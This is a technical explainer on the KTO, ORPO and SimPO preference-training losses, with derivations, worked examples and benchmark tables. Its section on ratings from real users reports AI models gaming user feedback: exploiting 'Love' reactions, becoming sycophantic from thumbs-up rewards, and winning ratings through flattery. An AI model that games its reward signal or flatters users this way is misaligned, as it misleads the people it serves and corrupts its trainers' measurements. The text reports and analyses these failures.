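KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) keeps DPO's log-ratios but does not need paired responses. Each training example has a prompt, one response and a label marking the response as desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) derived the loss from prospect theory, an account in behavioural economics of how people judge gains and losses. Like the later BCO and NCA, KTO is a pointwise loss, which means it raises or lowers each response's probability separately. DPO and IPO are pairwise because their losses depend on the difference between two responses' log-ratios.

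Single ratings are appealing in practice because they are cheaper to collect than pairs. Lambert names the cost and complexity of collection as one of the two main difficulties with preference data. Each comparison requires two answers to the same prompt and a person qualified to judge between them. In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, the company's announcement of the method, Ethayarajh gives the example of two texts about the state of the Italian economy, which only a paid professional could compare. Single ratings, however, are often a by-product of ordinary business. For example, a company can mark a customer conversation as desirable if it ended in a sale and undesirable if it did not.

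### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, set out the version of the theory that KTO draws on. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as what they have now, and not by their total wealth. Their sensitivity diminishes with distance from that point, so the step from $100 to $200 matters less than the step from $0 to $100. They are also loss-averse, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. A value function v combines all three features. If z is the outcome minus the reference point,

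v(z) = z^0.88 for gains, and v(z) = −2.25 · (−z)^0.88 for losses

A gain of $100 has a value of about 58, a gain of $200 about 106, and a loss of $100 about −129.

The two constants are medians from an experiment in which 25 graduate students chose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts of money. The typical student would risk losing $100 on an even bet only for a possible gain of about $202. Later research supports loss aversion, though with a slightly smaller constant. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) found a mean of 1.955 across 607 estimates from 150 articles.

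Prospect theory also has a weighting function, which describes how people overweight rare events. Ethayarajh and colleagues left it out of KTO on the grounds that people never see a language model's full distribution of responses.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that DPO already owes some of its success to a resemblance to this theory. They define a human-aware loss (HALO) as any loss that one can write in the form

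loss = b − a · v(r(x, y) − average of r(x′, y′)), with a > 0

Here r is a reward, and the reference point is its average over a chosen distribution of comparison responses. The function v must never decrease and must be concave for gains, so that further gains add no more value than earlier gains of the same size.

They prove that DPO and PPO-Clip, the standard form of PPO, are both human-aware losses. For DPO, they use the implicit reward as the reward, the implicit reward of the rejected response as the reference point, and log σ(z) as v(z). In the worked pair, the chosen response has a reward of 0.2 and the reference point is −0.1, so the gain is 0.3. The value of that gain is log σ(0.3) = −0.554, which is the negative of the DPO loss.

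PPO-Clip compares each token with a reference point, the average of what the policy might have written at that position. It stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once the change passes a limit. The proof applies the definition loosely here. The definition requires a single function of the gain, but the limit on the value depends on how good the token is, so the value function changes from token to token.

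The class is broad. It does not require loss aversion, and the value function v can even be a straight line. But it excludes SLiC once SLiC adds its usual imitation term to its margin loss. IPO's loss does not obviously fit either, because it rises once the gap passes its target, so the corresponding value function would have to fall there.

### Deriving the KTO loss

KTO starts from DPO's formula for the reward, β times the log-ratio plus β · log Z(x). DPO cancels the Z term by subtracting the rejected response's reward. KTO has no second response, so it subtracts the average reward over all the replies the policy might write, called the reference point. For a single prompt, that average is β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · log Z(x). Subtracting it cancels the Z terms and leaves β times the difference between the log-ratio and the KL divergence.

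Ethayarajh and colleagues then put this difference into a value function. The exponent in the 1992 version made optimisation difficult, so they replaced the whole curve with the logistic function σ, which is also concave for gains and convex for losses. Write z₀ for the KL divergence, and λ_D and λ_U for the weights on desirable and undesirable examples. The losses are

desirable: λ_D · (1 − σ(β · (log-ratio − z₀)))

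undesirable: λ_U · (1 − σ(β · (z₀ − log-ratio)))

For the worked pair, with β = 0.1, z₀ = 0 and both weights set to 1, the chosen response has a loss of 1 − σ(0.2), or about 0.450, and the rejected response has a loss of 1 − σ(0.1), or about 0.475. Neither loss depends on the other response, so KTO could train on either one alone.

The comparison table in the SimPO paper prints KTO's loss with a plus sign before the undesirable term, where the original has a minus. Minimising the printed version would make undesirable responses more probable. This is almost certainly a misprint that did not affect the experiments, since Meng and colleagues thank one of KTO's authors for advice on reproducing its training.

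Because KTO uses σ where DPO uses log σ, the two methods learn most from different examples. The next table gives how strongly each loss raises the probability of a desirable response, omitting the common factor β. For DPO, the reference point is the log-ratio of the rejected response.

| Log-ratio minus reference point | KTO's push, β = 0.1 | DPO's push, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
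| −10 | 0.197 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Unlike DPO, KTO pushes hardest near the reference point and almost ignores examples far from it on either side.

### The reference point and the weights in practice

Computing z₀ exactly would mean sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow, so KTO estimates it from the current batch. The code pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with 0. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoided the matching responses because people had often picked them for being clearly good or clearly bad, which gives them unusually large rewards. The estimate is biased, but they defend it by arguing that a person's reference point would also be biased, towards recently rated outputs.

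The reference point z₀ is meant to penalise a model for raising the probability of desirable responses indiscriminately, because doing so also raises z₀ and the loss does not improve. On the worked pair, moving z₀ from 0 to 2 returns the chosen response's loss to 0.5. But training treats z₀ as a constant and passes no gradient through it, so the policy gets no direct signal to keep it low. z₀ only shifts where examples fall on the loss curve, and at β = 0.1 a shift of 2 changes the gradient on the chosen response by about 1%. The reference point therefore matters only when it is large compared with 1/β. If the model has already been through supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable responses, the estimate of z₀ quickly approaches zero, and users can set it to 0.

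The weights correct for uneven data. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping λ_D · n_D / (λ_U · n_U) between 1 and 1.5. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones and λ_U set to 1, λ_D would be between 10 and 15. They suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more than producing good ones.

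### PPO with dummy rewards

Before testing KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared existing methods on seven models: Pythia with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and Llama with 7, 13 and 30 billion. They trained all seven on the same mixture of three public preference data sets. GPT-4 then judged whether a model's answer was more helpful, harmless and concise than the target response for supervised fine-tuning.

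Two human-aware losses, DPO and a version of PPO, did at least as well at every model size as two methods outside the class, though the difference was significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. The other two methods were SLiC, used with its imitation term, and conditional fine-tuning, which marks training responses as good or bad and then asks the model for good ones. Because the four methods differ in many respects, the comparison cannot show that belonging to the class caused the difference, and the authors say it is impossible to call human-aware losses categorically better.

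More surprisingly, the crude PPO version matched DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B, where it fell well behind. It had no reward model and sampled no new responses. It trained on the fixed data set with a dummy reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. To keep training stable, it never updated the old policy against which PPO measures change. It also let token probabilities range from a quarter to four times their old values before clipping, instead of the usual range of around 0.8 to 1.2 times.

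The authors concluded from this that a binary signal might be enough, given the right loss. But counting six ties with DPO out of seven overstates the evidence. On models of up to about seven billion parameters, no method improved much on supervised fine-tuning, so matching DPO there was easy. Only the ties on Pythia-12B and Llama-13B are informative.

### Testing KTO against DPO

For their main comparison of KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size from 1 to 30 billion parameters. They ran both methods at DPO's usual learning rate, which probably lowered KTO's performance, since they found that KTO works best at a rate two to ten times higher.

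Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. On Llama-13B and Llama-30B, KTO alone was about as good as fine-tuning followed by KTO, which was not true of any other method tested. DPO models that had skipped fine-tuning tended to produce rambling answers and whole made-up conversations, while KTO kept answer length roughly constant.

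Each preference pair had supplied two of KTO's training examples, so KTO might have benefited indirectly from the pairing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, a growing share of the desirable examples was removed from Llama-7B's training data. KTO still matched or beat DPO with 90% of them removed and λ_D, the weight on desirable examples, set to 13.33. In the second, Mistral-7B was trained on the OpenAssistant data set with only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the reference responses 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so this test shows that KTO can work without pairs but not that it works better without them.

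Human judges saw a larger difference between KTO and DPO than GPT-4 did, and only the difference they saw was significant. In 214 comparisons for each method, the judges preferred the full KTO model's answers to the reference responses 72.9% of the time, and DPO's 62.1% of the time.

Another experiment used several modified versions of KTO to train the fine-tuned model behind Zephyr for one pass over UltraFeedback. GSM8K contains school math problems, and BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks.

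| Training | GSM8K (%) | BBH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| KTO, log σ as the value function | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight line as the value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, desirable examples at half weight | 47.0 | 30.5 |

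KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points in mathematics, but most of that lead disappears when log σ replaces σ in KTO's loss. In the same experiment KTO also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, though Meng and colleagues later found DPO ahead in all four of their set-ups.

### Ratings from real users

All of these experiments took their labels from preference data sets, not from the sales records or thumbs-up clicks that motivated the method. Companies that later used such records or clicks had mixed results. They used the ratings in reinforcement learning rather than KTO, but the faults lie in the ratings themselves.

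*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, describes user feedback as often binary, sparse and occasionally adversarial. Training a model to attract "Love" reactions increased those reactions by 28% in live tests, but the model also began to exploit the signal. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, this signal is often useful but may have helped make the update sycophantic.

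*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on commercial chatbots, explains in more detail how this can happen. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom did so for a clarifying question, even if it led to a good answer later. The share of positive ratings also varied widely by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by identifying the activity and ignoring the quality of the response.

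Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels anything that depends only on the prompt, such as a tendency to attract praise whatever the answer. KTO cannot correct for that tendency, because its reference point is a single number for the whole batch, computed from the models' probabilities and not from the ratings.

### Why KTO might work

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected KTO to compensate for its weaker labels by using more of them, but it matched DPO on the same data. One of their explanations is that KTO is less affected by wrong labels. A response labeled desirable may be mislabeled if the model gives it a very low probability, and KTO largely ignores such examples, whereas DPO would make a large update. They acknowledge that KTO can also ignore examples that are difficult but correct, and suggest countering this with a lower β and more passes through the data.

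Another explanation concerns how the two methods handle disagreement between people. Suppose that 60% prefer response a and 40% prefer b. At β = 0.1, DPO's ideal policy raises the odds of a over b by a factor of about 58. If the reference model favoured b by more than that, the policy still favours b. "Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" proves that KTO's ideal policy, with equal weights, always gives a, and describes this as a better worst case.

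By the ΨPO paper's standard, KTO's ideal policy is worse than DPO's. DPO's ignores the reference model only when a preference is unanimous, while KTO's does so with a majority of just 51%. Real training stops long before it reaches this ideal, and the vanishing gradient slows the approach, but KTO does not fix the problem that IPO addressed. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves point out that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

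*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* also proves that two reward functions can imply the same preferences but different human values, so a method can fit the preferences without maximising what people value. The two functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and the proof holds the reference point fixed while the reward shifts by that amount. If the reference point is instead the average reward for the same prompt, as in the derivation of KTO, it shifts by the same amount and the human values are the same.

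*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* is more cautious in its practical advice than in its theory. It recommends KTO for data that are already binary, especially if one label is much rarer than the other, and predicts that DPO will do better on pairs with little noise and few contradictions. It concludes that no single loss is best in every setting.

### How much of this depends on prospect theory?

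KTO's loss function keeps only two parts of the 1992 theory, a reference point and a curve that flattens in both directions. It drops the exponent of 0.88 and the weighting function. The logistic curve is symmetric, so KTO has no loss aversion when desirable and undesirable examples are weighted equally. The recommended range gives desirable examples at least as much total weight as undesirable ones. Counting undesirable examples twice as heavily, which is close to estimates of human loss aversion, reduced the BBH score from 52.6% to 30.5%.

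Membership in the human-aware class also doesn't predict which version works. According to the KTO paper, fixing the reference point at 0 takes KTO out of the class, yet that version did better on both tests in the table than the two that changed the value function and stayed in. The curve's flattening for losses seems to matter most, and the definition of the class doesn't require it. Prospect theory inspired that curve, but resistance to bad labels would justify it equally well. The paper also says that people almost certainly apply a different value function to text than to money.

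Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), two of whom had worked on KTO, later added the missing weighting function in *Humanline*. They assumed that people distort the probabilities of a model's outputs in the same way they distort the probabilities of gaining or losing money. Their versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO, a relative of PPO, limit each token's probability ratio before it enters the loss and regularly replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training, and the new versions closed that gap using stored responses.

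Most of the gain came from refreshing the reference model, which can be justified without the weighting function. The altered GRPO also worked in mathematics, where a program checks the answers. It matched online training there while sampling new responses 64 times less often. Human perception probably doesn't explain that result. Liu and colleagues suggest that it might still play a part because the model reasons in language, but they concede that prospect theory is not guaranteed to extend to generated text, and they consider it intractable to measure how people perceive so many possible outputs.

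## How do ORPO and SimPO work without a reference model?

DPO, IPO and KTO all score a response by the log-ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen reference model. ORPO (March 2024) and SimPO (May 2024) use only the probabilities from the model being trained. ORPO, from the South Korean university KAIST, adds a small penalty on rejected responses to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. SimPO, from the University of Virginia and Princeton, keeps the form of DPO's loss but scores a response by its average log-probability per token. In the SimPO paper's tests, SimPO beat DPO on two chat benchmarks, while ORPO, IPO and KTO mostly did not. Neither ORPO's loss nor SimPO's has a term that measures drift from the starting model, and SimPO relies largely on a low learning rate to limit that drift.

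### What a reference model costs and what it does

At every training step, DPO runs two models on two responses. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) points out that this takes four forward passes, and that dropping the reference model leaves two. Total computation falls by less than half, because training also needs a backward pass, which computes the gradient and usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. By that rule of thumb, the reference model accounts for about a quarter of the total.

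The reference model takes up less memory than the model being trained. A frozen model with eight billion parameters needs about 16 GB at 16-bit precision. The copy in training typically needs about 128 GB, because the optimiser stores several extra numbers for each parameter.

Meng and colleagues measured the savings with Llama-3-8B on eight H100 GPUs. SimPO used roughly 20% less time and 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. They add that DPO could match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model separately. With a fixed data set, the reference model's log-probabilities never change, so a program can compute them once, store them and unload the model.

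The reference model gives DPO a baseline for each response, so DPO does not penalise a response merely for being long or containing rare words. DPO also measures the KL penalty against this model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) tested how strong that penalty should be by training two fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback and measuring their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

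| β in DPO | Mistral-7B (%) | Tulu-2-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate text |

The best values were between 0.01 and 0.02, compared with the usual 0.1, but slightly lower values did serious damage. With a weak constraint, training sharply reduced the probability of the token that ends a response, and answers grew longer.

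Liu, Liu and Cohan then removed the reference model and used a response's total log-probability as its reward. This version scored 12.8% at its best setting, compared with 16.3% for DPO, and its answers averaged 744 tokens, compared with 359 for DPO. A loss without a reference model therefore needs another way to control length. ORPO and SimPO both use the average log-probability per token. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes ORPO's averaging as a form of length regularisation, although the ORPO paper introduces it without comment.

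### Why fine-tuning also raises rejected responses

ORPO grew out of an observation about supervised fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model from Meta, on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. The log-probabilities of the rejected responses still rose along with those of the chosen ones, and sometimes ended up higher.

The fine-tuning loss is the negative average log-probability of the chosen response's tokens. Minimizing it makes the correct next token more probable at each position and the alternatives less probable, but the loss doesn't depend on the rejected response. Because both responses answer the same prompt in similar language, much of what the model learns from the chosen one, such as dialogue format or topic vocabulary, also makes the rejected one more probable.

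In the usual pipeline, DPO trains the model to favor the preferred response over the rejected one after supervised fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues proposed doing this during fine-tuning, which removes a training stage and the reference model.

### The ORPO loss

Let P(y | x) be the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token, or equivalently the geometric mean of its token probabilities. ORPO defines

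odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

A P of 0.8 gives odds of 4, and a P of 0.2 gives odds of 0.25. The odds ratio is the chosen response's odds divided by the rejected response's odds. The full loss is

loss = −log P(y_w | x) − λ · log σ( log( odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x) ) )

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. The second, the odds term, has weight λ and shrinks as the odds ratio grows.

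Hong and colleagues say that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to produce the response than not to. That would be true if P were the probability of the whole response, but P is an average per token. In the worked pair, the chosen response has a P of 0.22, while the model's chance of writing that exact response is e^−30, or about one in ten trillion.

The rejected response in that pair has a P of 0.29, which gives it odds of 0.40. The chosen response has odds of 0.29, so the ratio of chosen to rejected odds is 0.72 and the odds term is about 0.87. The fine-tuning term is 1.5. At λ = 0.1, the setting for the paper's Mistral models, the total loss is 1.59, and the odds term contributes only 0.09 of it.

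The gradient of the odds term is

−δ · ( ∇log P(y_w | x) / (1 − P(y_w | x)) − ∇log P(y_l | x) / (1 − P(y_l | x)) ), where δ = 1 / (1 + odds ratio)

The ORPO paper omits the leading minus sign from this formula. The weight δ, which works like the weight in DPO's gradient, is 0.58 for the pair in the worked example.

The factors 1 / (1 − P) are new. Each factor rises with P, from 1.01 at P = 0.01 to 10 at P = 0.9, so the odds term acts most strongly on responses to which the model already assigns high probability. This contradicts the paper's description, in which the factors amplify the gradient when P is low.

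### Odds or plain probabilities?

Hong and colleagues decided against a simpler loss that uses the ratio of the two P values because they expected it to suppress rejected responses too strongly. Suppose the chosen response has a P of 0.8 and training brings whichever ratio the loss uses to 20, which makes the log σ term small. The rejected response would then need a P of 0.04 with the probability ratio, but only 0.17 with the odds ratio. Strong suppression is riskier in ORPO than in DPO because the model is still learning the domain.

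An experiment in the ORPO paper supports this argument. When the model was trained on UltraFeedback with the probability ratio, the average log-probability of rejected responses soon fell below −4. With the odds ratio, it fell that far only after the model had overfitted.

Scale explains some of this difference. Hong and colleagues drew 50,000 pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1 and showed that the log odds ratio spreads more widely than the log probability ratio. Its standard deviation is about 1.8 times as large, so multiplying the log probability ratio by 1.8 would give about the same spread, but they tried only multipliers of 0.2 and 1.

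The odds ratio and the probability ratio are also nearly equal when P is small. SimPO later used a probability ratio with a multiplier of 2 or more and trained without collapse, though it started from models that had already been fine-tuned. The odds ratio may be useful in one-stage training, but the ORPO paper does not show that a rescaled probability ratio would fail there.

### What ORPO achieved

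Hong and colleagues trained three OPT models, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the larger Phi-2 (from Microsoft), Llama-2 and Mistral. They trained the larger three only on UltraFeedback. The next table gives the raw win rates of these three on AlpacaEval 2 and on the original AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 1 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
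|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 2.7B | Fine-tuning | 48.4 | 0.1 |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | Fine-tuning, then DPO | 50.6 | 0.8 |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | ORPO | 71.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama-2, 7B | Meta's chat version | 71.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama-2, 13B | Meta's chat version | 81.1 | 7.7 |
| Llama-2, 7B | ORPO | 81.3 | 9.4 |
| Mistral, 7B | Zephyr-β (fine-tuning, then DPO) | 90.6 | 11.0 |
| Mistral, 7B | ORPO | 87.9 | 11.3 |
| Mistral, 7B | ORPO on cleaned data | 91.4 | 12.2 |

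These scores show that one training stage on one public data set can turn a pretrained model into a competent assistant. The Mistral models also scored 7.23 and 7.32 on MT-Bench's two-turn questions, although their training data contained only single-turn conversations.

These results are weaker evidence that ORPO beats DPO. The Mistral scores on AlpacaEval 2 have a standard error of about one point, so ORPO's 11.3% and Zephyr's 11.0% are effectively tied, and Zephyr had different training data. The paper's own DPO baselines were poor. Llama-2 produced unscorable output both after fine-tuning and after DPO. The learning rate for DPO was 5e-6, five times the default in the DPO paper, which may explain part of the failure. The Phi-2 comparison was also uneven, because fine-tuning ran for one pass through the data while ORPO could run for up to ten.

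A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters compared answers from OPT models trained with ORPO and with DPO. ORPO's win rate over DPO rose with the size of the OPT model.

| Model size | HH-RLHF: ORPO beats DPO (%) | UltraFeedback: ORPO beats DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 41.7 | 48.8 |
| 350M | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| 1.3B | 70.9 | 57.8 |

ORPO also beat PPO in 66% to 86% of comparisons. But the reward model is a narrow measure of quality, and all three policies are far smaller than the models people use as assistants.

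In tests on Mistral with the weight λ set to 0.1, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses stayed close together, and those of the rejected responses did not fall. With λ = 1, both fell and the gap widened. The higher weight raised MT-Bench scores in role-play and the humanities but lowered them in mathematics, reasoning and information extraction. So at the published setting, ORPO is mostly fine-tuning with a small preference penalty added. Hong and colleagues regard this as a strength and argue that a minor penalty is enough.

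ORPO also made a model's answers to the same prompt more alike than DPO did. For Phi-2, the average cosine similarity between answers was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after DPO.

### The mismatch that motivated SimPO

Meng and colleagues had a different objection to DPO, that it uses the reference model in training but not in generation. They argue that generation roughly follows the policy's average log-probability per token, which beam search uses to rank candidates, while DPO trains the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. A model can therefore achieve a low DPO loss and still give the worse response a higher average log-probability.

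In the worked example, DPO ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward, but the preferred response has a lower average log-probability (−1.5) than the rejected one (−1.25). On UltraFeedback, Meng and colleagues found that almost half of the training pairs a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward were in the wrong order by average log-probability.

SimPO therefore uses β times the average log-probability as its reward and subtracts a fixed margin γ:

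loss = −log σ( β · log π(y_w | x) / |y_w| − β · log π(y_l | x) / |y_l| − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the rewards in the worked pair are −3 for the preferred response and −2.5 for the rejected one. Their difference is −0.5, and subtracting the margin γ gives −1.5, so SimPO's loss is about 1.70. DPO's loss on the same pair is 0.554.

SimPO's β looks large only because it multiplies the average log-probability per token. On a 20-token response, β = 2 gives each token a weight of 0.1, the same as DPO's default β. On a 300-token response, the weight is about 0.007, close to the low values of β that suited DPO in tests by Liu, Liu and Cohan.

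The mismatch is real, but correcting it probably doesn't explain SimPO's scores. The models in the SimPO paper generated their AlpacaEval answers by random sampling and their Arena-Hard answers by taking the most probable token at each step. Neither procedure ranks whole responses by their average log-probability per token.

Better ranking did not always produce better writing either. As Meng and colleagues raised γ, the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly kept increasing, while the win rate rose and then fell. Liu, Liu and Cohan found something similar with total log-probability. Their reference-free model ranked 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 61% for their best DPO model, but the DPO model wrote better answers.

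### Length normalisation

Without a reference model, scoring responses by total log-probability would favour short ones. Suppose a rejected response has 20 tokens and a total of −30, an average of −1.5 per token. A chosen response of 40 tokens would need an average above −0.75 to score higher. Training would have to inflate the token probabilities of long responses, and Meng and colleagues found that this leads to long, repetitive output.

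The SimPO paper checked for length bias by measuring the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO falls in between because subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes some of the effect of length.

Normalisation also changes how much each response contributes to the gradient. In DPO every token in a pair has the same weight, so a long response can dominate the update. SimPO divides by length, so in the worked pair each token of the 40-token response counts half as much as each token of the 20-token one. The weight on the whole pair is σ(1.5), or 0.82, compared with 0.43 in DPO, because SimPO's reward ranks the rejected response above the preferred one.

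### The margin

The margin γ keeps the training signal strong until the chosen response leads by a certain amount. With γ = 0, the pair's gradient weight is one half when the two responses have the same average log-probability per token. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight is one half when the chosen response's average is 0.5 higher, so its tokens are typically about 1.65 times as probable as the rejected response's.

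*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) argues that this feature makes models overconfident, whether or not the response is factually correct, because the loss keeps pushing after the chosen response has overtaken the rejected one, until the lead exceeds γ/β. Strictly, the push never stops and only weakens as the lead grows. Unlike IPO's target gap, SimPO's margin can therefore be overshot without raising the loss.

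The best margin γ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 across Meng and colleagues' four main set-ups, and the required lead γ/β ranged from 0.12 to 0.8. As the margin grew, the average log-probability of even the chosen responses fell, and the generated text eventually degenerated.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, also found SimPO highly sensitive to γ. They replaced γ with a margin for each pair, calculated from a second model trained to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The length-normalised version of their method scored 17.8% on Mistral-Base, compared with 21.8% for SimPO, but slightly outperformed SimPO in one Llama-3 set-up. Their method avoids a search over margins but requires training another model.

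### SimPO's comparison with the other losses

Meng and colleagues compared the losses in four set-ups. For the two Base set-ups, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on a public set of conversations and then trained them on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. For the two Instruct set-ups, they started from the instruction-tuned versions of these models. Each model wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a small ranking model picked the best and worst as the chosen and rejected responses. They trained with each method for one pass through the data and tuned its learning rate and other settings separately.

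The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-Base (%) | Mistral-Instruct (%) | Llama-3-Base (%) | Llama-3-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

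SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points. The paper also tested four other methods, and SimPO beat the best of the five by 3.6 to 4.8 points. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led DPO by between 7.5 points on Llama-3-Base and 1.2 on Llama-3-Instruct, where the confidence intervals overlap. On MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO and SimPO scored the same in each of the four set-ups, which is consistent with that benchmark's poor record at separating models.

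IPO, KTO and ORPO all scored below DPO in every column of the table. Meng and colleagues remark that "many variants of DPO do not empirically present an advantage over standard DPO". Results on Arena-Hard were less uniform. On Mistral-Instruct, ORPO scored 20.8% and KTO 17.9%, against 16.3% for DPO, and on Llama-3-Base, IPO scored 17.8% against 15.9% for DPO.

In their comparison, Meng and colleagues started ORPO from the same fine-tuned models as the other methods, instead of using its original one-stage form, because this gave better results than starting from the pretrained models. Their finding weakens ORPO's claim that a separate fine-tuning stage is unnecessary. Later work tested that claim directly.

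The comparison had some flaws. The settings listed for SimPO allow 12 combinations of β and γ at each learning rate, while DPO had three values of β, the lowest being 0.01. Two tables in the paper also give different Llama-3-Base scores for RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO, apparently because some rows changed places. This does not affect the methods in the table above.

Jang and colleagues later got similar results in three of the four set-ups. On Mistral-Base, they report 21.8% for SimPO and 15.1% for both DPO and ORPO. When they corrected Arena-Hard scores for the style of answers, SimPO led DPO by about seven points on Mistral-Base but by only one on Llama-3-Instruct, so its advantage depends on the starting model.

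### Which parts of SimPO matter?

Meng and colleagues removed each new part of SimPO in turn. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Mistral-Base (%) | Mistral-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with no margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO with no length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |

Length normalisation is essential, since SimPO scores well below DPO without it. Removing the margin lowers the score by 4.7 points on Mistral-Base, most of SimPO's lead over DPO, but by only 1.2 points on Mistral-Instruct.

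Length normalisation raised DPO's score to 21.0% on Mistral-Base, almost level with SimPO, but lowered it on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since chosen and rejected responses differed systematically in length for Mistral-Base but had similar lengths for Mistral-Instruct. Removing the reference model therefore contributed little to SimPO's score on Mistral-Base.

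In July 2024 Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment with a stronger reward model choosing the pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2% and SimPO's from 44.7% to 53.7%. Changing the labels helped each method more than switching from DPO to SimPO did. The better data also narrowed the difference in raw win rate, with both methods at 47.5%. SimPO's remaining lead in the length-controlled rate came from its shorter answers.

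### What keeps SimPO near its starting point?

SimPO's loss can stay the same while the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability. The same is true of DPO and IPO, but they at least compare each change with the starting model. Meng and colleagues concede that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's output degenerates.

SimPO has no reference model to keep the trained model close to its starting point. "SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" reports that, with proper tuning, the model still did not drift far. It attributes this to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the tendency of large models to learn new material without forgetting the old. The paper found a reasonably small KL divergence from the starting model, but measured it on the chosen responses of held-out pairs, so the test could miss changes in text that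 only the trained model would write.

Soon after the release of the Llama-3 models, users reported that the models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, a problem the chat benchmarks had not revealed. Meng and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several learning rates and tested it on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| SimPO learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
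|---|---|---|---|
| No SimPO training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4e-7 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5e-7 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 1e-6 (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

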